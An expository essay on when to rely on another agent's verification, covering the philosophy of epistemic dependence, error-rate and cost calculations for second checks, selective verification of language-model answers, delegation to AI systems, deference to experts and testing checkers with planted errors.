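# Relying on another agent's verification: how trust in a checker is earned, passed on and lost

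## What it means to rely on someone else's check

Relying on someone else's check means acting on a claim because another person, institution or machine has examined it, without repeating the examination. Patients do this when they take a tablet that a regulator has approved, and mathematicians do it when they cite a theorem whose proof they have never read. Philosophers study the practice under the headings of testimony and *epistemic dependence*, while engineers and computer scientists study it in terms of error rates, proofs and protocols. They all face the difficulty that a check saves work only for people who do not repeat it, and those people must take something on trust.

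### Roles and error rates

An engineer calculates the load that a footbridge can bear, and a colleague examines the calculation and passes it. The builder must then decide whether to start work or pay for another examination. The engineer is the *author*, the agent that makes a claim or produces a piece of reasoning. The colleague is the *checker*, who examines the claim and passes or rejects it. The builder is the *relying agent*, who acts on the checker's verdict without repeating the whole check. Institutions and computer programs can fill any of these roles, and one agent can fill several. For example, the checker is also a relying agent when she takes the strength of the steel from a published table.

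Checkers make two sorts of mistake, and each has its own measure. The *detection rate* (d) is the share of wrong claims that the checker rejects. The *false alarm rate* (f) is the share of correct claims that the checker rejects. Neither is quite what the builder wants to know, which is how likely a calculation is to be wrong given that it has passed. That probability is the *residual error*, and it also depends on how often authors are wrong in the first place (b):

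residual error = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

If a checker with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% reviews 1,000 calculations, 100 of them wrong, she passes 10 wrong calculations and 855 correct ones. The residual error is 10 in 865, or about 1.2%. If half the calculations are wrong, the residual error rises to 50 in 525, or about 9.5%. Her signature is therefore weaker evidence that a calculation is correct when the authors are careless, even if her detection and false alarm rates stay the same.

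The false alarm rate hardly affects the residual error in this example, but it does mean that 45 sound designs go back to their authors. A checker can usually catch more errors by rejecting more of everything, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* argues that in science, every choice of method trades the reliability of positive results against the reliability of negative ones and against the power of the method. Everyone else must trust the research community to have chosen a suitable balance. The builder likewise accepts the checker's judgment of how much caution a footbridge needs.

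### Competence, honesty and whether the check took place

The builder sees the checker's signature but no error rates. The signature is an *attestation*, a statement by the checker that she has checked something. The builder may have to trust three separate things: that she is competent to find errors, that she honestly reports what she finds, and that she did the check she says she did.

These can fail independently. Suppose the checker in the first batch stamps 30% of the files without opening them. Her detection rate over the whole batch falls to 63%, 37 wrong calculations get through, and the residual error is about 4%. Suppose instead that she opens every file but does not report a third of the errors she finds. Then 40 get through and the residual error is about 4.5%. A diligent, honest but less able checker could produce similar figures. The builder could not tell from a count of bad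 bridges which fault was at work, and the faults need different remedies, since training does not help if the checker never opens the file.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, the starting point for much of the philosophical discussion, gives the last of these conditions a central place. On his account, a layman's reason for believing an expert is a reason to think that the expert has actually carried out the necessary inquiry. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, defines trustworthiness as competence and sincerity alone. A competent checker who glances at a tidy page, sincerely concludes that it is right and signs would seem to satisfy both conditions without having properly checked the page. When relying on checks, it is therefore safer to ask separately whether the check took place.

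A pass can also record different kinds of examination. The builder could check the *result* by loading the finished span with sandbags and measuring how far it bends. This requires no knowledge of how the author reached the number, but it can pass an answer that is right by luck because two slips cancelled out, which they will not do on the next bridge. Checking the *reasoning* means going through the steps, which exposes the slips but doesn't test whatever the checker takes as given, such as the soil survey. Checking the *person* means looking at licences, past work and conflicts of interest. This changes the estimate of how often this author is wrong, or how often this checker notices, but doesn't test this calculation.

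Laymen mostly have to judge the expert rather than the argument. Hardwig observes that charges of bias, bad faith or covering for colleagues matter much more when a layman faces an expert than they do among peers, who can test the argument and so need not care as much about the motives of whoever made it. A layman can expose the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but beyond that he has to ask other experts. Experts do not check everything either. Hardwig notes that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy, so other scientists have often read the reasoning behind a published finding without testing the result.

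### Trust and assurance

In 1994 Toshio and Midori Yamagishi separated trust from *assurance*. An agent has assurance when a mechanism or incentives leave the other party no room, or no reason, to act otherwise. Trust covers whatever the other party is still free to decide. If the checker's software withholds the signature until she has opened every page and re-entered every sum, the builder has assurance that she opened the pages but must still trust that she thought about them. A contract that makes her pay for a collapse gives weaker assurance, which holds only as far as investigators can trace a collapse to her.

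The distinction affects how much a good record is worth. A checker who behaves well only under close supervision may have the same record as one who would behave well without it, so an agent who plans to remove the supervision needs to know which kind of checker it is relying on.

In a second paper, published in 1991, Hardwig thought that assurance could not fully replace trust in science. In Kappel's account of that paper, Hardwig finds that self-interest would not keep researchers honest, because too few cheats are caught and the same people deal with one another too rarely. He also does not think that the regulation of science reliably detects fraud. He concludes that scientists have to trust one another's character as well as their skill.

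### Hardwig's argument and the charge of blindness

Hardwig begins his 1985 argument with two of his own beliefs, that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He has the evidence for neither, and he doubts he could ever get it for relativity, given his struggles with freshman calculus. He then describes two people, A and B. A has evidence for a proposition p. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. According to Hardwig, this gives B good reasons to believe p, even if B could not carry out A's inquiry, judge its merits or even understand it. Anyone who denies this must call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and must accept the odd consequence that people become less rational as their culture's knowledge grows.

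Researchers are in the same position as laymen for much of their working lives. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, described the work to him. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

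Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, notes that scientists sometimes collaborate because gathering the evidence would take one person too long or cost too much, and sometimes because a project needs expertise from several disciplines. A relying agent could overcome the first obstacle with more time and money. If it lacks the expertise, however, money would only let it hire another expert, and it would have to rely on that expert too.

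The usual objection to relying on an expert is that it makes belief blind. Moretti explains in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* that the belief is blind in the sense that the believer typically does not know, and often could not know, what evidence the expert has. The objection rests on an old ideal of rationality, which Hardwig finds in Kant's maxim to think for oneself. Hardwig accepts that the belief is blind but denies that this is a fault. He argues that people can choose where to be independent, but someone who tried to be independent everywhere would end up with cruder, less tested and therefore less rational beliefs.

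The 1991 paper, as Kappel reconstructs it, also argues that those who reject blind knowledge must accept one of three alternatives: that nobody knows anything in fields with too much evidence for one person to take in, that a person can know something while ignoring most of the best evidence for it, or that groups know things and individuals do not. Hardwig dismisses the first two as implausible and sets aside the third, although in 1985 he had offered it as perhaps the more palatable conclusion.

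This reply shows that some blindness is unavoidable, but it does not show that a particular act of reliance is sound. Kappel explains when reliance is sound. On his view, belief on trust can amount to knowledge if the source is trustworthy and the trust is both *discriminating* (it tends to settle on trustworthy sources) and *defeater-sensitive* (it gives way to strong enough signs that something is wrong). A builder who would accept any signature does not know that his bridge is safe, even if he happens to have a good checker. But the builder need not do the selecting himself. A licensing board that keeps incompetent engineers out of the profession can do it for him, even if he has never heard of the board. Working scientists seem to meet these conditions at least in part. *Epistemic Trust* describes their leaps of faith as not completely blind, since they have indirect ways of assessing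 colleagues whose work they cannot judge directly.

Hardwig and Kappel differ over when a layman may refuse to accept what experts claim. Hardwig says the layman can raise objections but must let the experts judge them, and may refuse only on grounds such as the experts' bias or dishonesty. If the experts disagree, he should suspend belief where he can. Kappel counts evidence against the claim itself as a possible reason to withhold belief. Kappel's rule seems better for anyone acting on a check. A builder who sees the first span of a bridge sag has reason to stop, even if he can't find the mistake in the calculation.

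### Whether a pass is evidence

Hardwig also claimed, more strangely, that B's reasons for believing p are not evidence for p. He argued that the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before, and that any chain of appeals to authority has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects this claim. As Moretti explains Almassi's argument, the claim creates a problem for Hardwig's own position, because experts rely on other experts all the time. If testimony is not evidence, then many experts have no evidence for what they assert. The layman believes them because he thinks they have evidence, and he would often be wrong about that.

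Moretti adds a proof from probability theory. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and K the proposition that the expert has sufficient evidence for p. He assumes that

- E makes K more likely, and K makes p more likely;
- once the layman knows whether K is true, learning E does not make p any less likely.

The probability of p given E is an average of its probability with K and its probability without K, weighted by how likely K is once the layman has heard the expert. The first assumption means that E shifts weight towards K, where p is more likely, and the second means that E lowers neither of the two values in the average. So Pr(p | E) > Pr(p), and in that sense the assertion is evidence for p. In an invented example, p has a probability of 0.95 if the expert has the evidence and 0.4 if not. If the assertion raises the probability of K from 0.2 to 0.9, the probability of p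 rises from 0.51 to about 0.9.

Moretti restricts the argument to mathematics and natural science, because a famous economist who predicts a fall in share prices may cause one. Dishonest checkers are another exception. If the authors who buy signatures are mainly those whose work would not pass, then a signature with no check behind it makes the claim *less* likely to be right than no signature would, and the second assumption fails. Apart from such cases, Moretti's argument is stronger than Hardwig's, and the formula for residual error already treats a pass as evidence in Moretti's sense. Whichever of them is right, B's reasons still depend on A's, and Hardwig thought that most of his other conclusions needed only this point. If the checker had no good grounds for the pass, the builder's confidence has no support, however sensibly he came by it.

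### Kernel and context

A check moves trust from one place to another. Suppose a child asks for a video game and promises not to play it during exam week. Parent and child lock the game and the console in a safe with a time-delay lock. The parent no longer has to trust the child's willpower, but does have to trust the safe and to believe that a closed safe means no playing. The safe is the *kernel*, the mechanism that does the verifying. The *context* is everything else the parent has to believe for a closed safe to be evidence that the child is keeping the promise.

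The parent can inspect the kernel to see whether the bolt holds, whether the delay works, and whether the back panel is thin enough to pry off. Inspecting the safe won't show whether the child means to play at a friend's house or buy a second copy. The parent has to judge that from common sense and knowledge of the child, which seldom give the same certainty. Still, the safe and this judgment each require less trust than a teenager's resolve does. An app that sends an alert whenever someone starts the game would be a different kernel. It would reveal a broken promise but not prevent one, so it would help only a parent who can act on the alert.

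In the footbridge example, the kernel is the examination of the calculation. The context includes the assumptions that the builder will use the concrete named in the drawings and that the town will keep lorries off the deck. A checker's error rates describe only the kernel. Even if she caught every error in the calculations she examined, the bridge could still collapse under a lorry, because the claim she passed was about pedestrians.

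Two cryptocurrency failures show that the kernel and the context can fail separately. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in its code and drained about $50 million. A mathematical proof that the program met its specification might have prevented the loss, although the software that checks such proofs also has bugs. TerraUSD was a digital currency designed to stay at one dollar through automatic exchange with a sister token, LUNA. In 2022 holders lost confidence in the arrangement, and the two currencies together lost about $45 billion in market value in under a week. The code ran as written, but the peg depended on people continuing to want LUNA, which the specification did not cover.

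## When relying on a check is better than repeating it

A builder who is satisfied about the concrete and the lorries still has to decide whether one check of the calculation is enough. A second check costs money and delays the work, and it prevents a loss only if it finds an error the first checker missed.

### The residual error and the threshold rule

A claim that has passed is either wrong and missed, which happens with probability b(1 − d), or right and not rejected, which happens with probability (1 − b)(1 − f). By Bayes' rule, the residual error r is the first of these as a share of the total:

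r = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Dividing the two terms gives the odds that a passed claim is wrong, which equal the original odds, b/(1 − b), multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − f). With a prior error rate of 10%, a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a pass cuts the odds by a factor of 9.5, and the residual error is about 1.2%, as before. If the checker catches only half the errors, a pass cuts the odds by a factor of 1.9, and the residual error is about 5.5%. Improving the detection rate has a larger effect when the rate is already high. Raising it from 90% to 95% halves the odds of an error, while raising it from 50% to 55% lowers them by a tenth.

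Now suppose that acting on a wrong claim costs L, that a second check costs c, and that it would catch a share d₂ of the errors that got past the first. Without the second check, the expected loss is rL. With it, the builder pays c and still expects to lose r(1 − d₂)L. The second check therefore pays only if

c < r × d₂ × L

Suppose a wrong calculation would cost the builder £2 million and the second checker would catch 90% of the errors the first one missed. A second check is then worth at most about £20,800 after a pass from the better of the two first checkers, and up to £99,400 after a pass from the weaker one. A £30,000 check is therefore worth buying only after a pass from the weaker checker. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, a third check after two good checks would be worth only about £2,200.

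The rate d₂ applies to claims that have already passed, so it is usually lower than the second checker's ordinary detection rate. A second checker who uses the same method and tables as the first tends to miss the same errors. If she catches only 30% of what the first checker missed, her work is worth at most £6,900. A builder with little engineering knowledge might catch 10%, so his check would be worth at most £2,300. Similarly, Hardwig's layman does well to rely on experts because he would find few of the errors they missed.

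False alarms make a second check less attractive. If rejecting a sound design costs F in delay and redrawing, the builder should add (1 − r)f₂F to the cost of the check, where f₂ is the second checker's false alarm rate. With F at £100,000 and f₂ at 5%, the most he should pay after the better first check falls from £20,800 to £15,900. Only about 17% of the designs the second checker rejects would really be wrong, because the first check leaves so few wrong ones. A 17% chance that the design is wrong would still justify a redesign at these stakes, but it is cheaper to ask the two checkers to compare their findings first.

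The value of a second check rises in proportion to the cost of failure. For a garden bridge whose failure would cost £20,000, the same second check is worth about £200. A signature can therefore be good enough for one agent and not for another, even though the chance of a remaining error is the same for both.

Reversibility lowers the loss from being wrong. Suppose the builder would notice 80% of the errors during a load test, when replacing the span costs £200,000, and each of the other 20% would cost the full £2 million. The average loss per error is then £560,000, and the second check is worth about £5,800. Most of that value comes from catching the errors that nobody would otherwise notice in time, so being able to undo a mistake is of little use without a way of spotting it.

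Delay adds to the cost of checking. If the second check takes three weeks and an idle crew costs £5,000 a week, an £8,000 check costs £23,000 in total and is no longer worth buying. The builder may be able to avoid the delay by using those weeks to dig foundations that any design would need. It often makes sense to start with reversible steps and wait for the second opinion before taking an irreversible one.

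### Accepting, rejecting or escalating

The threshold rule treats all passed claims alike. If the first check gives a degree of confidence instead of just a pass, the relying agent can save the expensive check for doubtful cases. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out how to do this for language models' answers. Their *weak* check is a cheap score between 0 and 1, such as another model's rating of the answer. Their *strong* check is expensive and correct by definition, and represents something like an expert's inspection. A policy uses the score to accept the answer, reject it or escalate it to the strong check.

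They judge a policy by three rates:

- the share of wrong answers that it accepts without escalating;
- the share of correct answers that it rejects without escalating;
- the share of all answers that it escalates.

Because the strong check makes no mistakes, the first rate equals 1 − d for the whole arrangement and the second equals f.

If the score is *calibrated*, meaning that a share w of the answers that score w are correct, then accepting such an answer has an expected loss of (1 − w)L, rejecting it has an expected loss of wF, and escalating it costs c. The policy with the smallest expected loss is to accept if w is above 1 − c/L, reject if w is below c/F, and escalate in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove this two-threshold theorem with penalty weights instead of money. With the bridge figures and a strong check that costs £30,000, the builder should accept designs that score above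 98.5%, reject those below 30%, and escalate the rest. The upper threshold is the same as the earlier rule for a second check that catches every error. If the strong check cost more than about £95,000, it would never be worth using.

A calibrated score can still be useless. If 80% of answers are correct, a checker that scores every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A useful score must also be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1.

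Real scores are seldom perfectly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that learns where to set the thresholds. The user sets target rates for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Whenever a strong check shows that an answer is wrong, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the answer had scored above it, and otherwise lowers the threshold slightly. It adjusts the rejection threshold in a similar way when an answer turns out to be correct. It also sends a few randomly chosen high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the strong check, because otherwise it could accept bad answers indefinitely without detecting them.

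Their second theorem needs no assumptions about the questions, the language model or the quality of the weak score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of wrong acceptances exceeds its target by no more than

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

Here N is the number of wrong answers so far, q is the lowest probability of a random strong check, and η is the step size for moving the thresholds. The same bound holds for wrong rejections, with N counting correct answers. The guarantee holds even when the weak score is poor, but the algorithm then has to escalate more often.

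The bound is loose for modest amounts of data. With 10,000 wrong answers, a 10% chance of a random check, a step size of 0.05 and δ at 5%, the share of wrong answers accepted could exceed the target by about 10 percentage points, so a 5% target guarantees only that the share stays below about 15%. In practice, with a 5% target on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the algorithm accepted between 4.7% and 5.3% of the wrong answers.

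The other test used four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, which a language model solved one digit at a time. A second model scored each move, and a program that had the solution served as the strong check.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
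| Selective, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

Nearly half of the strong checks could be skipped while reducing the share of puzzles solved by only about one percentage point. A smaller share could be skipped on the hardest MATH problems, where the scores were less sharp. On those problems, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks when it escalated everything.

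These tests used older models, and in both, the strong check used the answer key. They show how many strong checks an agent can skip, but not how well the method would work with a human expert who also makes mistakes. The error rates are also averages over all answers. An algorithm could meet a 5% target by wrongly accepting 1% of the errors on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, so someone who only has hard problems would face four times the target rate.

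### Why small differences in ability can change who checks

In the cases so far, the agent that spends effort on a check also bears the loss from a mistake. Employees often bear only part of that loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system without checking, or delegate it and check the output. The AI system is the author, and the worker is both the checker and the relying agent.

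The worker chooses the share of tasks to delegate, x, and the effort to put into checking, s. More effort gives a higher detection rate d(s), with diminishing returns. When the worker finds an error, he redoes the task by hand. If he succeeds with probability p_w and the AI system with probability p_a, the overall chance of success is

(1 − x)p_w + x[p_a + (1 − p_a)d(s)p_w]

In the model, checking never rejects a correct output. The worker weighs the value of success against the effort of doing the work manually, checking it and redoing it.

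For any given effort, the chance of success and the expected cost both change linearly with x, so the worker's utility is G(s)x plus a constant, where G(s) is what he gains by delegating a task instead of doing it by hand. Because a straight line is highest at one of its ends, he should delegate everything if G is positive at the best level of effort and nothing if it is negative. A tiny change in ability that moves G across zero therefore moves x from 0 to 1.

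In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure. Doing a task by hand reduces his payoff by 5(1 − β), where β is his efficiency. Checking with effort s reduces it by s and gives a detection rate of 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is his ability to check. If he delegates without checking, he loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 from the lower success rate and saves 5(1 − β), so he breaks even at β = 0.72.

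A worker who is poor at checking (α = 0.1) does everything by hand if his efficiency is just above 0.72, and he succeeds 75% of the time. If his efficiency is just below 0.72, he delegates everything, checks nothing and succeeds 65% of the time. The worker is about equally well off either way, but delegation lowers the employer's utility from about 7.1 to 4.9, because success is worth 26 more to the employer than failure and the employer counts only 30% of the worker's costs.

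A small increase in α can also switch a worker abruptly from manual work to checked delegation. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 does everything by hand if α is 0.35. If α is 0.36, he delegates everything and checks it with about three-quarters of the maximum effort. His success rate falls from 75% to about 74%, so the employer is slightly worse off with the better checker.

The change from unchecked to checked delegation is continuous, although Huang and colleagues describe sharp transitions among all three ways of working. In their formulas, checking effort rises gradually from zero at this boundary. With an efficiency of 0.5, for example, the best effort is zero until α reaches about 0.18, then rises to 0.15 at α = 0.20 and 0.37 at α = 0.25. The worker starts to check when the first bit of effort passes a version of the threshold rule, in which the AI system's error rate, the gain in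 detection and the value of catching an error together outweigh the burden of checking. Catching an error is worth less than the full loss it would cause, because the worker must redo the task and may fail again.

The jumps also depend on the straight line. In an extension of the model, Huang and colleagues add a penalty of 0.1x² for fitting delegation into the work. The poor checker then moves gradually from no delegation to full delegation, though still over a small drop in efficiency, from 0.72 to 0.68.

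A better AI system can make the outcome worse. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the break-even efficiency rises from 0.72 to 0.86. A poor checker with an efficiency of 0.8, who used to work by hand and succeed 75% of the time, now delegates without checking and succeeds 70% of the time. If the employer can observe the effort spent on checking, it could reward that effort directly, which makes checked delegation more common in the model. Tight time limits can have the opposite effect, because they may rule out both manual work and thorough checking.

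There is little evidence yet that real workers behave this way. Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The reported rates correspond to 17 fully correct cases for the clinician alone, 14 for the AI system alone and 15 for the clinician with the AI system's output. The clinician's estimated detection rate of 9.3% therefore depends on the one-case difference between the last two figures. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to use the model, and it should be treated only as that.

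### Letting someone else decide

A single residual error is not enough to determine whether a relying agent should hand over a range of decisions with different stakes. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that an agent defers to an expert when, for any decision, it prefers using the expert's probabilities to using its own current ones. The expert decides on the relying agent's behalf, so only the relying agent's gains and losses count.

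They show that this preference is equivalent to a condition called *total trust*. Let X be any uncertain quantity, such as the profit from a bridge, and let t be any number. Then

E_you[X | E_expert[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

If you learn only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate must also be at least t. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

Total trust in an expert supports letting her choose between two options for you. Let X be the amount by which the first option beats the second. The expert picks the first option when her estimate of X is at least zero. Because you totally trust her, your own estimate of X is also at least zero once you learn that she picked it, so you expect her choice to be at least as good as the alternative. The same reasoning applies when she picks the second option. The full theorem extends this to any finite number of options.

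If total trust fails, there is some decision you would rather make yourself than leave to the expert. Suppose that on learning the expert values a gamble at £100 or more, you would value it at only £90, and that her other possible estimates are all below £99. If she chooses for you between the gamble and a sure £99, she will take the gamble only when she values it at £100 or more, and in those cases you would prefer the money. You would therefore do better to take the £99 yourself than to let her choose.

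Total trust is weaker than the rule philosophers call *Reflection*, which is to adopt the expert's probabilities as your own. *Local trust*, a post based on the same work, gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster. When she says there is a 75% chance of rain, you become only 70% confident, because you think she overstates slightly. But when you learn only that her forecast is at least 75%, you become 75% confident. Total trust requires you to be certain of rain when she is, so these figures imply that you expect her to say 75% five times as often as 100%.

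Suppose a bet wins £28 if it rains and loses £72 if it doesn't, and Alice takes it whenever she says 75% or 100%. You expect to lose £2 on average when she says 75%, but you gain £28 when she says 100%. Averaged over both forecasts, you expect to gain £3 each time she bets, so before you hear the forecast you should prefer to let her decide. You would do better to hear the forecast and then decide for yourself, since you could turn down the bet at 75%. Total trust only involves comparing the expert's opinion with the one you hold now, so you may still be able to improve on her opinion once you have heard it.

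Reflection has a further problem with experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose a fault is in either pier A or pier B, and you think the two are equally likely. You also know that the expert will be 90% confident of A if the fault is in A, and 80% confident of B if it is in B. If she tells you she is 90% confident of A, you can be certain that the fault is there. Copying her 90% would ignore what you know about how her confidence depends on where the fault is. You should still let her choose where to dig, because she always favours the right pier.

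A popular fix is to adopt the opinion the expert would hold if she learned what the expert's opinion was. This rule is too weak. If she were always 80% confident of the wrong pier, you could satisfy it and still know she would dig in the wrong place every time.

Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough to justify letting her decide for you. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible states of the world, to which you give probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert's probabilities will be one of three sets: 45%, 10% and 45%; 15%, 70% and 15%; or 30%, 10% and 60%. If you learn that her probability for any proposition is above some level, yours will be too, and the same holds for conditional probabilities. Now consider a bet that pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert expects to gain under any of her three sets, so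 she takes the bet. You expect to lose 0.26 by taking it and nothing by refusing, so you should not let her decide. The bet depends on a weighted mixture of all three states, and trust in her answers about single propositions doesn't cover that.

You can totally trust someone on some questions and not on others. You might let Alice decide whether to cancel a picnic but ignore her views on share prices. For any one quantity, Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if you expect her estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting her to be more accurate on one popular measure isn't enough, because another measure may give more weight to the errors that matter for your decision.

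A checker's decision to pass or reject a design, unlike a probability, reflects her own view of which mistakes are worse. Suppose a builder receives a pass from the checker who catches half of all errors. The remaining 5.5% chance of a wrong calculation carries an expected loss of about £110,000, more than the £100,000 cost of rejecting the design and starting again. He should not rely on that pass alone, although it may be good enough for someone with less to lose. If the checker told him the probability instead, he could apply his own threshold.

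## How a checker shows that it is reliable

All of these calculations use the checker's error rates, which the builder does not know. He could count the mistakes in a batch of her verdicts, but if he could do that well, he would probably not need her. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the difficulty to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Scientists can judge a colleague using their own opinions about the subject, but a novice has none that he trusts enough to use.

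### Finding the right answers another way

Goldman's solution is that a question can be hard at one time and easy at another, so a novice can wait for the outcome and compare it with what the expert said. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, someone who can't mend an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after the repair.

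Goldman adds that successes of this kind are seldom lucky guesses, because a doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. A checker's correct verdicts are weaker evidence of skill, since she can only pass or reject. If 10% of calculations are wrong, a checker who passes everything without reading it will be right 90% of the time.

Outcomes also take a long time to appear. In the earlier batch of 1,000 calculations, the better checker passed 10 wrong ones, and a checker who catches half the errors would pass 50. If one wrong calculation in five causes visible trouble within ten years, the builder will see about two failures in that time with the better checker and ten with the other. With only 100 calculations, he might well see none with either. He will learn almost nothing about false alarms, because nobody builds the rejected designs.

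*Planted errors* show sooner whether a checker is reliable. Someone who knows the correct result adds a mistake to a sound calculation, puts the altered calculation among the ordinary files and sees whether the checker rejects it. The test should include some sound calculations too, because a checker who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, by sending them three papers, each containing nine major and five minor deliberate errors. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Training made little difference to how many errors they found.

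The share of planted errors that a reviewer reports can be lower than the share they could detect, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. A reviewer in a similar BMJ test later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. His list would have counted as three errors found and the rest missed, although he had in effect rejected the paper. But reviewers also seem to miss many problems in papers without planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

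The builder can instead pay for a *spot check*, a full re-examination of a few files that the checker has passed. This uses real cases and directly measures the error rate that remains after checking, but most of the effort goes into re-examining correct files. Only 1.2% of the calculations that the better checker passes are wrong, so 60 spot checks would find no errors about half the time. If he planted 60 errors instead, the better checker would miss about six, and the checker who catches half would miss about 30.

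### What a clean record proves

A *beta distribution* is a convenient way to keep score. It describes how likely each possible detection rate is, using two numbers, α and β, that behave like counts of past catches and misses. After s further catches and m further misses, the new distribution has parameters α + s and β + m, and the estimated detection rate is

(α + s) / (α + β + s + m)

An agent can estimate a checker's detection rate with a beta distribution, setting the parameters α and β to 1 if every rate seems equally likely at the start. If the checker then catches 9 out of 10 planted errors, the estimate is 83%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If she catches 90 out of 100, the estimate is 89%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed using the same distribution to turn customers' feedback into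 reputation ratings for online trade.

Often the checker catches the error in every test, and the builder then needs to know how high her miss rate could still be. If she misses a share x of errors, the chance that she misses none in n independent tests is (1 − x)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when x is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 60 tests without a miss, the builder can be 95% confident that her miss rate is at most about 5%. Here, 95% confidence means that a checker with a miss rate above 5% would catch all 60 errors less than one time in twenty. A single miss in the 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%.

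In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no deaths or even no complications. The rule also works for spot checks. In an example from Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010), a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages can conclude that fewer than 15% of the pages contain one, and 200 clean pages lower the limit to 1.5%.

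The 95% upper limit is a poor figure to put into the threshold rule, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. With a 5% miss rate, the residual error is about 0.58% and a second check of the footbridge is worth up to £10,500. But 5% is close to the worst case. The beta estimate after 60 clean tests is a miss rate of 1.6%, which makes the second check worth only £3,400, yet a builder who used the limit would be willing to pay £8,000 for it.

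One weakness of the beta estimate is that it depends on the starting values of α and β. If both start at ½, another common choice for someone who claims to know nothing, the estimated miss rate is 0.8% and the second check is worth £1,700. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the starting values on what the agent already knows. The builder might know, for instance, that newly licensed engineers usually miss about a tenth of errors.

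### Rare errors and hard cases

The number of tests a builder needs grows in proportion to the loss he is guarding against. Suppose he wants to be 95% confident that he can safely skip a £30,000 second check that would catch 90% of the remaining errors. He needs about 20 clean tests for a footbridge that would cost £2 million to lose, but about 21,000 for a dam that would cost £2 billion. Nobody is likely to plant that many errors, so paying for the second check is more realistic for the dam.

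Some dangerous kinds of error are also rare. If one planted error in 100 concerns wind, a set of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of that kind. If it includes none, a perfect score is no evidence that the checker would notice that wind could shake a bridge apart. The tester can avoid this problem by planting more of the dangerous errors than would occur naturally, as long as he scores them separately.

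Separate scores matter for hard cases too. Suppose 57 of the 60 planted errors are easy to spot and three are hard. A checker who catches every easy error and has an even chance of catching each hard one has a one in eight chance of a perfect score. A perfect score would limit her overall miss rate to about 5% for that mix of cases, but her three successes on hard errors would only limit her miss rate on those to 63%. If the builder then gives her only difficult bridges, he should use the second figure.

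The BMJ reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error, while Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular not to count on reviewers to notice errors that concern a study's context. A paper's conclusion can also affect how many errors reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers received one of two versions of a paper that differed only in how it described the main finding. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between the treatments than in the one that reported a positive result. A journal that tested its reviewers by planting errors only in papers that reported no difference would therefore overestimate how well they examine papers with positive results.

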